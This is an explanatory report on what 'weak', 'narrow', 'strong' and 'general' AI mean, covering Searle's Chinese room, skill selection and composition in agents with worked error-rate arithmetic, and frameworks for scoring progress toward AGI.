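# Weak AI as AI well short of strong AI: what separates mastering single skills from general ability

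## What "weak", "narrow", "strong" and "general" AI mean

Weak AI is artificial intelligence that falls substantially short of strong AI, meaning a system with the general ability of a human mind. A weak system masters single skills, such as playing chess or planning a route, but cannot combine them or choose among them. This is a working definition with no known author, and older definitions are still in use. Philosophers use "weak AI" for a view about what we can learn from computers about the mind. Engineers mostly use it for a program that does one job. In everyday English, "weak" also suggests a machine that does its job badly. An argument that a system is safe because it is "weak" can fail because the word changes meaning partway through.

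### Searle's distinction

The philosopher John Searle introduced the terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Weak AI, to which he had no objection, is the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state and test hypotheses about thinking more exactly. Strong AI is the view that a computer running the right program literally understands things and has other mental states, and that the program thereby explains how people do the same. Both terms name positions rather than kinds of machine.

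He argued against strong AI using the example of a program that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions this, because it had stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI took this as evidence that the program understood the story.

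Searle responded with a thought experiment known as the Chinese room. He imagines himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to return in response to which others, based only on their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions", and the symbols he returns "answers". With good enough rules, his answers match a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it has no understanding at all, not even the partial understanding he has of German.

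*The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out Searle's argument in three steps. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that would make anything running it understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without understanding Chinese. Therefore strong AI is false. Many critics accept that Searle would not understand Chinese but deny that this refutes strong AI. According to the "systems reply", he is only one part of a larger system of rules, notes and data, and the whole system understands. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do every step in his head, leaving no part of the system outside him, and still not know the Chinese word for hamburger. Defenders of the "virtual mind reply" suggest that running the program might create a second mind, in which case Searle's failure to understand Chinese proves little about whether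 that mind understands it.

Philosophers have not settled this dispute, but for the study of ability, its outcome matters less than Searle's assumption that the program performs flawlessly. Because he assumes this, no exam result or benchmark score could count against his conclusion.

### How the words came to describe ability

Engineers needed a different distinction because of how their field had developed. According to *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), John McCarthy's 1955 term "artificial intelligence" originally referred to machines with the general cognitive ability that people have. Building such machines proved much harder than expected, and over the following decades researchers turned to solving one type of problem at a time. The paper argues that in such work the programmer or data scientist supplies much of the intelligence by finding a way to reach one particular goal, and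 nobody is building a machine that could find the way itself.

In an August 2005 Forbes essay quoted in *Advanced Human Intelligence* (Treder, 2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil defines "narrow" AI as machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence at specific tasks, such as routing e-mails, diagnosing heart disease and landing aircraft. He uses "strong" AI to mean machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence. He estimates that matching all the regions of the brain would take about 10 quadrillion calculations a second, a hundred times what IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer then managed, and expects $1,000 to buy that much computing power by around 2020. In the extract in Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), he says the remaining controversy is about the algorithms.

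Kurzweil's use of "strong AI" is very different from Searle's. Kurzweil means a level of ability whose arrival can be forecast. Searle holds that no program is enough to produce a mind, so faster hardware brings strong AI in his sense no closer.

Goertzel (2007), an AI researcher, believed he had picked up the term "narrow AI" from Kurzweil. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel apply it to programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis, driving or theorem-proving, and contrast it with "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he and Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 under the provisional title "Real AI", asked friends for something less provocative, and took Shane Legg's suggestion of "AGI". They learned some years later that Mark Gubrud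 had used the phrase in 1997. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* credits the 2002 coinage to Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss.

Goertzel had two reasons for avoiding "strong AI". Its natural opposite is "weak AI", which seemed an insult to the makers of existing systems when Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, was "a rather strong chess player". And Searle had already given "strong AI" a meaning in philosophy. (Goertzel's paraphrase of that meaning is loose: he describes it as the idea that we should credit a mind to anything that behaves as if it had one, whereas Searle's strong AI is a claim about what running a program amounts to.)

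The term "AGI" was appealing partly because it echoed the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists associate with IQ tests, according to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023). The echo suggests that general intelligence is a single thing that a system has more or less of, which may be true of people but not of machines. The same paper concedes that the term has no broadly accepted precise definition.

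Despite Goertzel's objections, "weak" stayed in use as a synonym for "narrow". Hanssen and Nichele (2019), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Demarcations*, treat weak, narrow and applied AI as one category and AGI, strong AI and full AI as the other. A piece in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, also treats soft versus hard, weak versus strong, and narrow versus general as the same distinction. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) still describes "narrow (or weak)" AI as focusing on a specific task.

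Some works mix the philosophical meaning of these terms, which concerns minds, with the engineering meaning, which concerns range of tasks. *Scientists in silico?* (2017) credits Searle with distinguishing general-purpose AI from AI with a limited remit, but the Searle passage it quotes discusses minds and understanding and does not mention range. *The Language Labyrinth* (2023) does the reverse, making consciousness, intentions and perhaps emotions part of AGI. Work on machine consciousness still uses Searle's own sense. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), for example, describes strong AI as the attempt to realise mental states in a computer.

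Even authors who use these terms to describe ability define them differently. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, uses three levels. His weak AI is narrower than human intelligence, as in chess computers and route planners. His strong AI resembles human intelligence in flexibility or generality, and he thinks chatbots are increasingly making it a reality. His third level, AGI, matches or exceeds people across many tasks. Six years earlier, Hanssen and Nichele had classed all current and near-future AI as weak. The difference is partly due to progress in AI since then and partly due to their stricter definition of strong AI, which required the ability to learn and perform any intellectual task.

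### Three things "weak" can mean

These usages refer to three properties of a system: having no mind, doing few tasks, and performing its tasks poorly. None of the three implies either of the others.

Deep Blue outperformed people at chess and could do nothing else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) remark in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car with a chessboard in full view of its camera could not submit a valid move. Such systems are weak in range but can perform well at their own task.

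A general chatbot is nearly the reverse case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 2022 large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it) could write poems, college essays and computer code, and pass professional exams. That range is too wide to call "few tasks", and "low performance" does not fit well either, because performance varies from task to task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and to make errors that few people would make, even in domains where it excels.

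The last case is a hypothetical system that can do everything a person can do, equally well, but experiences nothing. It is like the Chinese room with a much bigger rule book. It is weak only in the sense of having no mind, which should not reassure anyone worried about what it might do, since by definition it can do whatever a person could. Having no mind can mean lacking understanding or lacking consciousness. Searle's 1980 argument was about understanding, but by 2010 he was describing his conclusion in terms of consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the original argument does not directly support this shift. A robot might have a dog's level of consciousness but understand no language, which would give it some kind of mind but rather little ability.

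### The working definition

Unless noted otherwise, "weak AI" in this report means AI well short of strong AI. Such AI masters single skills but cannot integrate them or choose among them. A skill is a reliable ability to do one kind of task. Integration means using several skills together on one task, so that one skill can use another's output. Choice means deciding, without outside help, which skill, next step or goal a situation calls for.

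Suppose a phone has three separate apps that translate, plan routes and play chess, all very well. Its owner receives a letter in Polish inviting her to an address across town. She translates the letter with one app, copies the address into the route planner and sets off. The phone had every skill the task needed, but she had to choose which apps to use, and in what order, and carry the address from one to the other. The phone is weak AI because it cannot choose and combine its skills itself. Improving each app would not change that, and the classification does not depend on whether the phone is conscious.

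Narrow AI is a system built for one task or domain, however well it performs there, so the phone as a whole is weak but not narrow. General-purpose AI does many kinds of task, with no claim that it matches people at them. Wang and Goertzel, however, use "general-purpose capability" to describe AGI itself, and they include the ability to generalise to fundamentally new areas. AGI is a system that matches or surpasses humans across most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary in breadth and level. Under a Google DeepMind statement that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, AGI must match humans on most cognitive tasks, while the philosopher Susan Schneider's "strict AGI" must be indistinguishable in behaviour from a normal human on ordinary ones.

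The vaguest part of the working definition is "substantially short", because it includes no way to measure the distance. The EA Forum's *Artificial intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, separates two senses of "human-level". In the demanding sense, a system must reach human level in each capacity that makes up human intelligence. In the weaker sense, the capacities need only add up to the human total. Suppose a system had twice the human level in nine capacities out of ten and a tenth of it in the last. With equal weights, its average would be 1.81 times the human level, which meets the weaker standard, but it would fall far short of the demanding one because of the last capacity. The definition doesn't specify which standard to use or how to weight the capacities.

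A system can also meet some of the definition's three parts but not others. A machine with roughly the abilities of an ape, for example, might integrate its skills and choose sensibly among them, yet be unable to read and fall well short of a human mind. The definition leaves open whether to call such a machine weak.

That gap allows rival tests. One is whether a system can combine and choose skills, with distance from the human level secondary. Another is breadth, measured by how many human tasks a system can do and how well. A third is how readily a system learns skills that nobody prepared it for. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any single dividing line is worth drawing, because they think general intelligence has too many dimensions to reduce to one scale without arbitrary weights.

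Four disputed questions decide how much hangs on the choice between these tests:

- Does great skill in one domain show a general ability to reason, or only skill in that domain?
- Can current systems combine their skills and choose among them, or do people and surrounding software still do that for them?
- Which dangers require general ability, and which could a system with a few strong skills cause?
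- How long does a safety analysis stay valid if it covers only near-term systems below the human level?

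## The line drawn at combining and choosing skills

The argument for drawing the line here is that a collection of separately mastered skills, however large, is not a mind, because someone outside it still has to choose which skill to use and combine the results. The phone's owner did both with her Polish letter, and a thousand more apps would only have given her more to choose from.

Rosa and Feyereisl (2016), in *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*, similarly treat skills as building blocks for a general system. They put more weight on how a system gradually gains skills and how those skills work together than on any single skill. A newborn has almost no chance of learning to get to the airport from scratch, but a child who can already walk and open doors can use both skills to get there, even though she learned neither for that purpose.

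### Skills, selectors and composition

Research on AI agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks over several steps, offers definitions precise enough to test this case. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, describes a skill as having up to three parts: a short description of what it does, instructions for doing it, and sometimes an outside tool such as a calculator. A skill library is a set of skills. A selector is a function that takes the situation so far and the library's descriptions, and returns one skill. The description is the only part of a skill that the selector uses, much as the phone's owner picks an app by its name without knowing how the app works.

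The system runs in a loop. The selector picks a skill, the system carries it out and adds the output to a record, and the selector uses the updated record to pick again. Composition happens when one skill's output becomes another skill's input, as when the translated address goes into the route planner. The output must be in a form that the next skill can accept. Integration, in the working definition, is composition that the system manages by itself.

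Li measures a selector by its accuracy:

ACC(σ, S) = E[ 1{ σ(τ, D) = s*(τ) } ]

Here S is the library, D is the set of descriptions, σ is the selector, τ is a task drawn at random from some range of tasks, and s*(τ) is the best skill for that task. The term 1{…} equals 1 when the selector picks the best skill and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over tasks. An accuracy of 0.95 means the selector picks the best skill for 95% of tasks.

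Accuracy in this sense depends on the particular library and range of tasks. A selector that does very well with three apps may do badly with two hundred, especially if many of their descriptions look alike. The formula also assumes that every task has a known best skill. That is reasonable if the task is to add some numbers and the library has one skill for adding, but nobody knows which skill is best for a request like "what should I do about this letter?"

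It is also unclear where one skill ends and another begins. *SoK* (2026), a review of work on agent skills, defines a skill to include the conditions under which it applies and the way other programs can call it, and allows one skill to call another. A travel assistant that translates letters, extracts addresses and plans routes could then count as one skill, with the integration hidden inside it. Whether a system "masters single skills but cannot combine them" thus depends partly on how finely someone has divided its abilities, so a fair test has to fix the list of skills first.

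### Three levels of choice

The simplest kind of choice is finding the skill that fits the current step. The letter is in Polish, so the translation app fits. A single call to Li's selector makes only this kind of choice.

Choosing the next step is harder, because the system must work out what to do and in what order. *Generative Skill Composition for LLM Agents* (2026) treats this as a prediction problem in which the system is given a task and a library of 196 skills, and must predict which skills the task needs, how many and in what order. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this planning and separate it from execution, or carrying out the steps. For an agent booking a flight, a plan might be to check the times, baggage allowance and reviews for each flight, apply any discounts, and then choose by cost and travel time. Even with a perfect plan,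 the agent could make an execution error, such as misreading a baggage allowance.

Choosing a goal means deciding what is worth doing. The letter's recipient might have a deadline in the morning, or might not much like her host. A travel assistant with flawless translation and routing would still take her across town to a party she should have declined. The formal schemes above do not cover this choice, because they take the task as given. Rosa and Feyereisl likewise expect a user to specify the goal. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) describes the field as moving from one-off matching towards sequences of decisions that respond to events, but finds no shared formal objective for choosing skills.

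Steps and goals are not fully separate. "Find the address" is a step towards getting to the party, but it is also a small goal, so any system that plans well already sets some goals for itself. It may still have no way to choose its top-level goal.

This creates a problem for the working definition, which describes choice as deciding which skill, next step *or* goal a situation calls for. If one of these abilities is enough, an automatic telephone switchboard arguably passes. Requiring all three would classify as weak a system that carries out any assignment brilliantly but never picks its own. That seems too strict, since an employee who never questions an assignment can be extremely capable.

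### A worked example

Suppose a task has five steps and the system has four skills. The right skill completes its step 95% of the time, and a wrong skill always fails. If the system picks the right skill 95% of the time, its chance of getting one step right is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Its chance of getting all five right is 0.9025 to the fifth power, or about 60%. If it picks among the four skills at random, its chance at each step falls to 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.2375, and it completes only about one task in 1,300.

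| How the system chooses | Success if each skill works 95% of the time | Success if each skill always works |
|---|---|---|
| At random among four skills | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| Correctly 95% of the time | 59.9% | 77.4% |
| Always correctly | 77.4% | 100% |

The top row supports the working definition, since perfecting every skill does almost nothing for a system that cannot choose among them. But a system that always chooses correctly also succeeds on just 0.1% of tasks if its skills work only a quarter of the time. The example shows that choice is necessary for long tasks, but gives no reason to think that it matters more than skill.

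Published estimates also multiply success rates. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay within their permissions, multiplies the rate of correct skill selection by the rate of correct execution and calls the result an optimistic upper bound. *Less Is More* (2026), a study of chatbots that answer questions about program code, calculates that an agent taking nearly five steps at 90% accuracy per step would succeed about 59% of the time. This fits the agent's poor results, although the study did not isolate compounding errors as the cause.

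Small improvements also compound. If p is the chance of success at each step, Sinha and colleagues show that the chance of completing the task drops to a level s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. With p at 0.9025, the system falls below an even chance at the seventh step. If both error rates fall from 5% to 1%, p rises to 0.9801 and the system stays above an even chance for 34 steps. This makes a sharp boundary hard to draw, because a system that seems unable to combine its skills on a thirty-step task might only need to do what it already does more reliably, with no new faculty for combining them.

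All these figures assume that errors are independent, so the chance of success at each step stays the same whatever happened before. In practice, failures often cluster. A smudged letter may cause errors at every step while a clearly printed one causes none, and *Grounded Scaling* (2026) shows that such clustering can raise overall success above the product of the success rates at each step. If every failure in the example fell on the same tasks, the system would complete 90.25% of all tasks. Overall success is lowest when no two failures fall on the same task. *Raven* (2026) proves, without assuming independence, that the chance of failure is at most the sum of the error rates at each step. In the example, that sum is five times 9.75%, or 48.75%, so the system would complete at least 51.25% of tasks.

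Seeing their own earlier mistakes can also make language models more likely to make new ones. Sinha and colleagues found this effect when they gave models a complete plan and all the necessary information. Models that reasoned at length before answering largely avoided it.

The example also gives the system the correct order of steps, so it doesn't need to plan. *Raven* counts the chance of picking a valid plan separately. If the system picked a valid plan 95% of the time, its overall success would fall from 59.9% to 56.9%.

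Error correction changes the success rate far more. *Grounded Scaling* gives this rate as [1 − (1 − δ)^r]^k, where δ is the chance that one try at a step succeeds, r is the number of tries allowed at each step and k is the number of steps. With two tries per step, the 60% system reaches about 95%. With ten, even the system that picks skills at random reaches about 71%.

The formula behind that last figure assumes that something can tell when a try has failed, so the figure is weaker evidence against the need for choice than it appears. A system that picks blindly but recognises success does much of its choosing when it checks the result. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that most current agents have limited means of detecting and undoing an early error. The formula also assumes that repeated tries are independent. A selector that confuses two skills because their descriptions look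 alike will probably confuse them again. If it always does, retries can repair only the errors in execution, and success cannot rise above 77.4%. A limited budget reduces the gain further, since ten tries allow two per step on a five-step task but only one per step on a ten-step task.

### The router objection

Now suppose a programmer adds a small program to the phone. If a photograph contains foreign text, the program sends it to the translation app. If the translation contains an address, it sends that to the route planner. If the photograph shows a chessboard, it sends the photograph to the chess app. The phone can now deal with the Polish letter by itself. These few lines of rules have hardly brought it closer to a human mind, yet it seems to pass the test because it chooses among its skills and combines them.

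One response is that the router is a separate component, so the skills themselves still do not choose. This does not help, because the definition concerns the whole system. Li's experiments also suggest that the location of the selector matters little. Li took teams of agents, each with its own role, and rewrote the roles as skills inside a single agent. On tests of mathematics, coding and question answering, accuracy changed by between −2 and +4 percentage points. (The result doesn't strictly cover the phone, since Li requires all the agents to use the same underlying model and the phone's apps are different programs.)

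A better response is that the programmer did the choosing in advance, although people can still choose when parents and teachers have shaped in advance how they do it. The test is how well the rules work in cases that the programmer never considered, and here defenders of the definition can point to novel combinations of skills, unforeseen situations and conflicts between skills.

Novel combinations are the weakest of these. A library of 196 skills allows about 289 billion five-step sequences if skills can repeat, and no programmer could write a rule for each. But a router can decide one step at a time, and a handful of rules for single steps can produce sequences that nobody wrote down. The reply therefore rules out a system that looks up whole plans in a table, but not the phone's router.

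Unforeseen situations cause it more trouble. Suppose the address is on an island and the phone has no app for boats. A selector in Li's sense must return some skill from the library, even if none fits. *RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026) describes a system in which a language model may pick no skill when none suits the task. That avoids a bad choice, but the owner still can't reach the island. Even a skill that seems to match can fail. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) finds that agents go wrong when they retrieve the wrong skill, use one in the wrong context, follow one too rigidly, or face a task that needs rethinking. Better matching rules might fix the first two faults, but not the others.

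This reply works against simple routers, but it becomes a question of degree against better ones, because every system, like every person, eventually meets a situation it can't handle. The definition does not specify how unfamiliar a situation the system must handle.

Two skills can conflict even when both give correct results. A translation app correctly translates an invitation to a party that starts at seven, and a route planner correctly shows that the last bus home leaves at half past six. A programmer could add a rule for late buses, but to settle conflicts that nobody foresaw, the system would have to weigh what each skill is for and decide, for example, whether this party is worth the price of a taxi. That is a choice of goal, which the router cannot make. Conflicts are therefore the best reply to the objection, provided that the definition does require a system to choose goals.

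There is an older argument that choosing well in general requires more than a router. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) sets out the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view that perception and language depend on modules, specialised systems that can use only their inputs and their own private store of information. This would explain why two equal lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them. Fodor denied that modules could settle what a person believes, because a module has no access to most of what is relevant. Anything a person knows might bear on any belief, and how well the evidence supports a belief depends partly on features of the person's whole set of beliefs, such as its simplicity.

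Fodor was writing about belief, but a similar point seems to apply to choosing skills. Whether the owner should take the bus tonight might depend on a strike she read about last week or on her host's cold. A router that works from short descriptions of apps has no access to either fact.

Fodor also argued that a mind made only of modules could not work, because something non-modular would have to supply each module with its inputs. If the same is true of the phone, any router good enough to pass the test must itself be general. Other philosophers dispute Fodor's argument. *On the input problem for massive modularity* (2004) denies that a wholly modular mind is incoherent in principle, though it accepts that Fodor has identified a real empirical problem. Peter Carruthers, who thinks the whole mind is modular, allows modules to use some outside information but not all of it. According to the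 encyclopedia, this leaves Fodor's argument intact for modules in his stricter sense. Richard Samuels argues that a system can have access to everything in a store of information without searching all of it, which also helps the router's defenders.

This suggests why a router with a few rules and a list of descriptions will fail outside familiar cases, though it doesn't prove that a router must be a general mind. To exclude the phone's router, the definition has to require good choices across some stated range of unfamiliar situations. The definition then becomes partly a measure of breadth, and systems can meet it to different degrees.

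### Systems that build their own tools

An informal definition from online discussion avoids some of these difficulties by describing strong AI as AI that can create weak AIs to solve its problems. A self-driving car can find many routes from one place to another, but if it is told to drive from California to Japan, it will not start building a boat. A strong AI would build the boat or write a program to design one.

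In Li's terms, the library is no longer fixed. When no skill fits, the system makes a new one, which the unforeseen situations required and the phone's router cannot do. Rosa and Feyereisl similarly define intelligence as the ability to acquire skills that make the search for solutions easier.

Taken literally, the suggestion is too strict. Most people, who are the standard for general ability, could not write a chess program. They deal with a missing skill by learning it, buying a tool or asking someone for help, so the test should probably count those too. But then the car can approach the standard gradually. A later version might check for a ferry, and the next might find a boat for sale and order it. Each version adds an ordinary feature to a route planner, and it is hard to say which one would turn the car into strong AI.

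The suggested standard is also too low if a person is allowed to set the problem. Ordinary machine-learning software can already build a narrow system from labelled examples, and nobody regards it as strong AI. A person decides what the new system is for, collects the examples and judges whether the result is good enough. To count as strong, a system would have to do that work itself, starting with noticing a problem worth solving. It would also have to learn new skills, which being good at combining existing ones does not guarantee.

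## The line drawn by breadth of ability or by capacity to learn

The boundary between weak and strong AI falls in different places depending on whether the test is breadth of ability or capacity to learn, and the two tests can give different results for people as well as machines. A bright six-year-old learns fast but cannot yet do much. An educated adult with severe memory loss can still do a great deal despite learning almost nothing new.

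### A grid of performance and generality

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies AI systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen standard. The performance levels, from lowest to highest, are Emerging (about as good as an unskilled person), Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (at least the 90th), Virtuoso (at least the 99th) and Superhuman (better than everyone). A later version of the paper renames Virtuoso "Exceptional".

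"Levels of AGI" gives each performance level a narrow form and a general form. Grammarly, a spelling and grammar checker, is Expert narrow AI because it does one clearly defined job very well. A general system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. To count as "Competent AGI", it must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, though it may do far better on some. In September 2023 the paper rated ChatGPT and its rivals Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, and so classed them as Emerging AGI.

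The researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the same chatbots were already AGI because they could discuss so many subjects and attempt so many tasks. Morris and colleagues reply that range is not enough if the answers are unreliable. That seems right as a test of strong AI, since someone who attempts any job but does most of them badly does not have wide ability.

The phrase "most cognitive tasks" is the grid's weak point, because applying it requires an agreed list of tasks. Suppose a list has 100 tasks and a system is Competent at 60 of them. Someone then splits ten of the tasks it fails into three smaller tasks each. The list now has 120 tasks and the system still passes 60, so it no longer passes most of them, even though the system is unchanged. The paper acknowledges that its placements are approximate and that firm ones would require a standard set of tasks.

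Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to treating generality as a yes-or-no property. A forecaster who wants to know what effect a system will have needs to know how general it is, and a label of "narrow" or "general" gives too little information. They propose five levels, plus a zero for systems that cannot do any task:

| Level | What the system can do |
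|---|---|
| G.1 | Master one task, without carrying the ability over even to closely related ones |
| G.2 | Master a group of closely related tasks, such as board games |
| G.3 | Work in several domains that need different cognitive abilities |
| G.4 | Work in the majority of human cognitive domains |
| G.5 | Do every human cognitive task in every domain |

AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, gets a rating of G.1, and Waymo's self-driving car gets G.2. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later chatbot that can also use tools such as a web browser, both get G.3. The two share a level because the scale is coarse in the middle, where G.3 covers anything from a handful of domains to just under half of them.

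Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rate the complexity of the goals a system can handle on a separate five-level scale, and the broader system does not always score higher. The car gets level 4 because it plans a route, avoids obstacles and balances safety against speed and comfort as traffic changes. ChatGPT-3.5 gets level 3 because it cannot reliably break a complicated request into parts. So the chatbot is closer to strong AI if the line depends on breadth, and the car is closer if it depends on handling competing goals. These ratings are judgements rather than test results, but the contrast is plausible.

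### Ten abilities and a total

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) try to supply the missing list of tasks. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". They take their list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model of human abilities. Psychologists built the model over more than a century by giving people many tests and grouping the ones on which the same people tended to do well. Most major intelligence tests now follow it.

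"A Definition of AGI" scores AI systems on ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points that are divided among narrower abilities. Long-term memory storage, for instance, has 4 points for linking unrelated pieces of information, 3 for remembering stories and events, and 3 for exact recall. A system's total score is the sum of its points, and 100% means AGI.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
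|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5's total is 30 points higher than GPT-4's. A third of that gain came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because it could not take in images or sound. Another 13 points came from mathematics and reasoning. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which the authors call perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI.

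The official website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists scores for only these two models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and has since replaced it with much stronger models, so its score of 57% describes the state of AI in 2025. The definition is a set of task descriptions that people grade by hand, so anyone can score a newer model, but two graders may reach different totals.

### What an average can hide

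Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can hide a missing ability. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, yet they add up the scores for separate abilities, which lets strong abilities offset a weak one.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a way to make the total depend more on the weakest abilities. The method replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

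AGI_p = [ (s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n ]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s_n are the scores for the n abilities, and p controls how far strong scores can compensate for weak ones. When p is 1, the formula is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. At 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, which gives low scores still more weight. For a system that scores 100 on one ability and 25 on another, the ordinary average is 62.5, the geometric mean is 50 and the harmonic mean is 40. Fourati's final score is the average of AGI_p over all values of p from −1 to 1.

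On this measure, GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is one point above the total in the table. Most of GPT-5's drop comes from its zero for memory storage. Raising that score from 0 to 30 out of 100 would increase the ordinary average only from 58% to 61%, but the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%.

The 16% figure depends heavily on how zeros are handled. A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, one millionth on a scale from 0 to 1. Using one thousandth instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean to about 31%. Fourati also points out that GPT-5's 24% is close to the 18% that its Pro version scored on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. But the first number is an average of ten abilities and the second is the percentage of puzzles solved, so the closeness could easily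 be a coincidence.

Penalizing a single gap so heavily is open to a more basic objection. A blind mathematician with full marks for everything except visual processing would have a geometric mean of zero, or 25% with Fourati's correction, yet nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. A missing ability matters when other abilities depend on it and nothing can replace it, and no formula that treats all ten abilities alike can identify those cases.

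Researchers disagree about whether tools and workarounds can make up for a missing ability. Chatbot users often paste whole documents into the model's input because it will not remember them from last week, and developers connect models to search engines because the models misremember facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say that they create a brittle illusion of general ability. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a follow-up to Google DeepMind's grid, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) would instead test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They concede that this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. If an agent keeps notes in a file and reads them every morning, the notes count as memory under DeepMind's approach, while Hendrycks and colleagues would treat them as a contortion.

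Averages can also hide differences in difficulty. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define a system's generality as its expected performance over a range of tasks, then show why a second measure is needed. Two systems may both pass half their tasks, but one may fail only the hardest while the other fails some trivial ones. They therefore plot success against difficulty and measure how tightly the successes cluster, counting a system with a tighter cluster as more general.

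That second measure can rate a far less able system as far more general. A system that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder scores 3.46, while one that solves every task up to difficulty 10 scores 0.11. The measure describes how predictable a system's failures are, which is useful to know, but it is a poor guide to breadth unless someone also reports how much the system can do.

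A simpler response is to publish the separate scores. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing them alongside the total, and Burnell and colleagues use no total. They list eight basic faculties (perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions) and two that combine them, problem solving and social cognition. Metacognition is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. For each faculty, they propose reporting the percentage of people in a sample whom the system outperforms. So far they have published such profiles only for imaginary systems.

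A profile of a system's abilities shows more than a total score, but drawing a boundary between narrow and general ability also requires a rule, such as that the system must beat the median person in all ten faculties. This rule is close to the demanding sense of "human-level" in which every capacity must reach the human standard. Burnell and colleagues say only that a system meeting the rule would probably do well in many real situations.

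### Which people, and which abilities

Breadth tests that compare AI with people are also criticized for using an arbitrary yardstick. The criticism is partly wrong, because the human mind is the standard for strong AI, so anyone asking how far a system falls short has to compare it with people. But the comparison involves many choices, and some of them change the result. Some philosophers raise a separate objection, doubting that human ability is general in the first place.

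One choice is which people to compare a system with. Suppose a system reads Polish badly, about as well as someone after two years of evening classes. Morris and colleagues would compare it with people who know Polish, and it would rank near the bottom. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing it with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. In most countries few of them know any Polish, so the same system would rank near the top. Hendrycks and colleagues set a score of 100% at the level of a highly proficient person who has mastered every ability tested, which few real graduates have.

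Researchers also have to choose which abilities to list. Hendrycks's group and Google DeepMind both draw on research into human cognition and list ten abilities each, but the lists differ. Mathematics is a separate item only on the Hendrycks list, where it carries a tenth of the marks, while attention and metacognition are separate items only on DeepMind's.

The score also depends on how the abilities are weighted. If memory storage counted for 30% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would drop from 57% to about 44%. If memory storage did not count, the score would be about 63%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, sensibly distinguishes the theory of abilities from the decisions made in applying it to AI. Psychologists developed the theory long before anyone wanted a verdict on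 AI, which protects it from the suspicion that it was designed to produce one. The decisions about how to adapt the tests, weight them and set a pass mark came later and were open to choice, so anyone who reports a score should disclose them.

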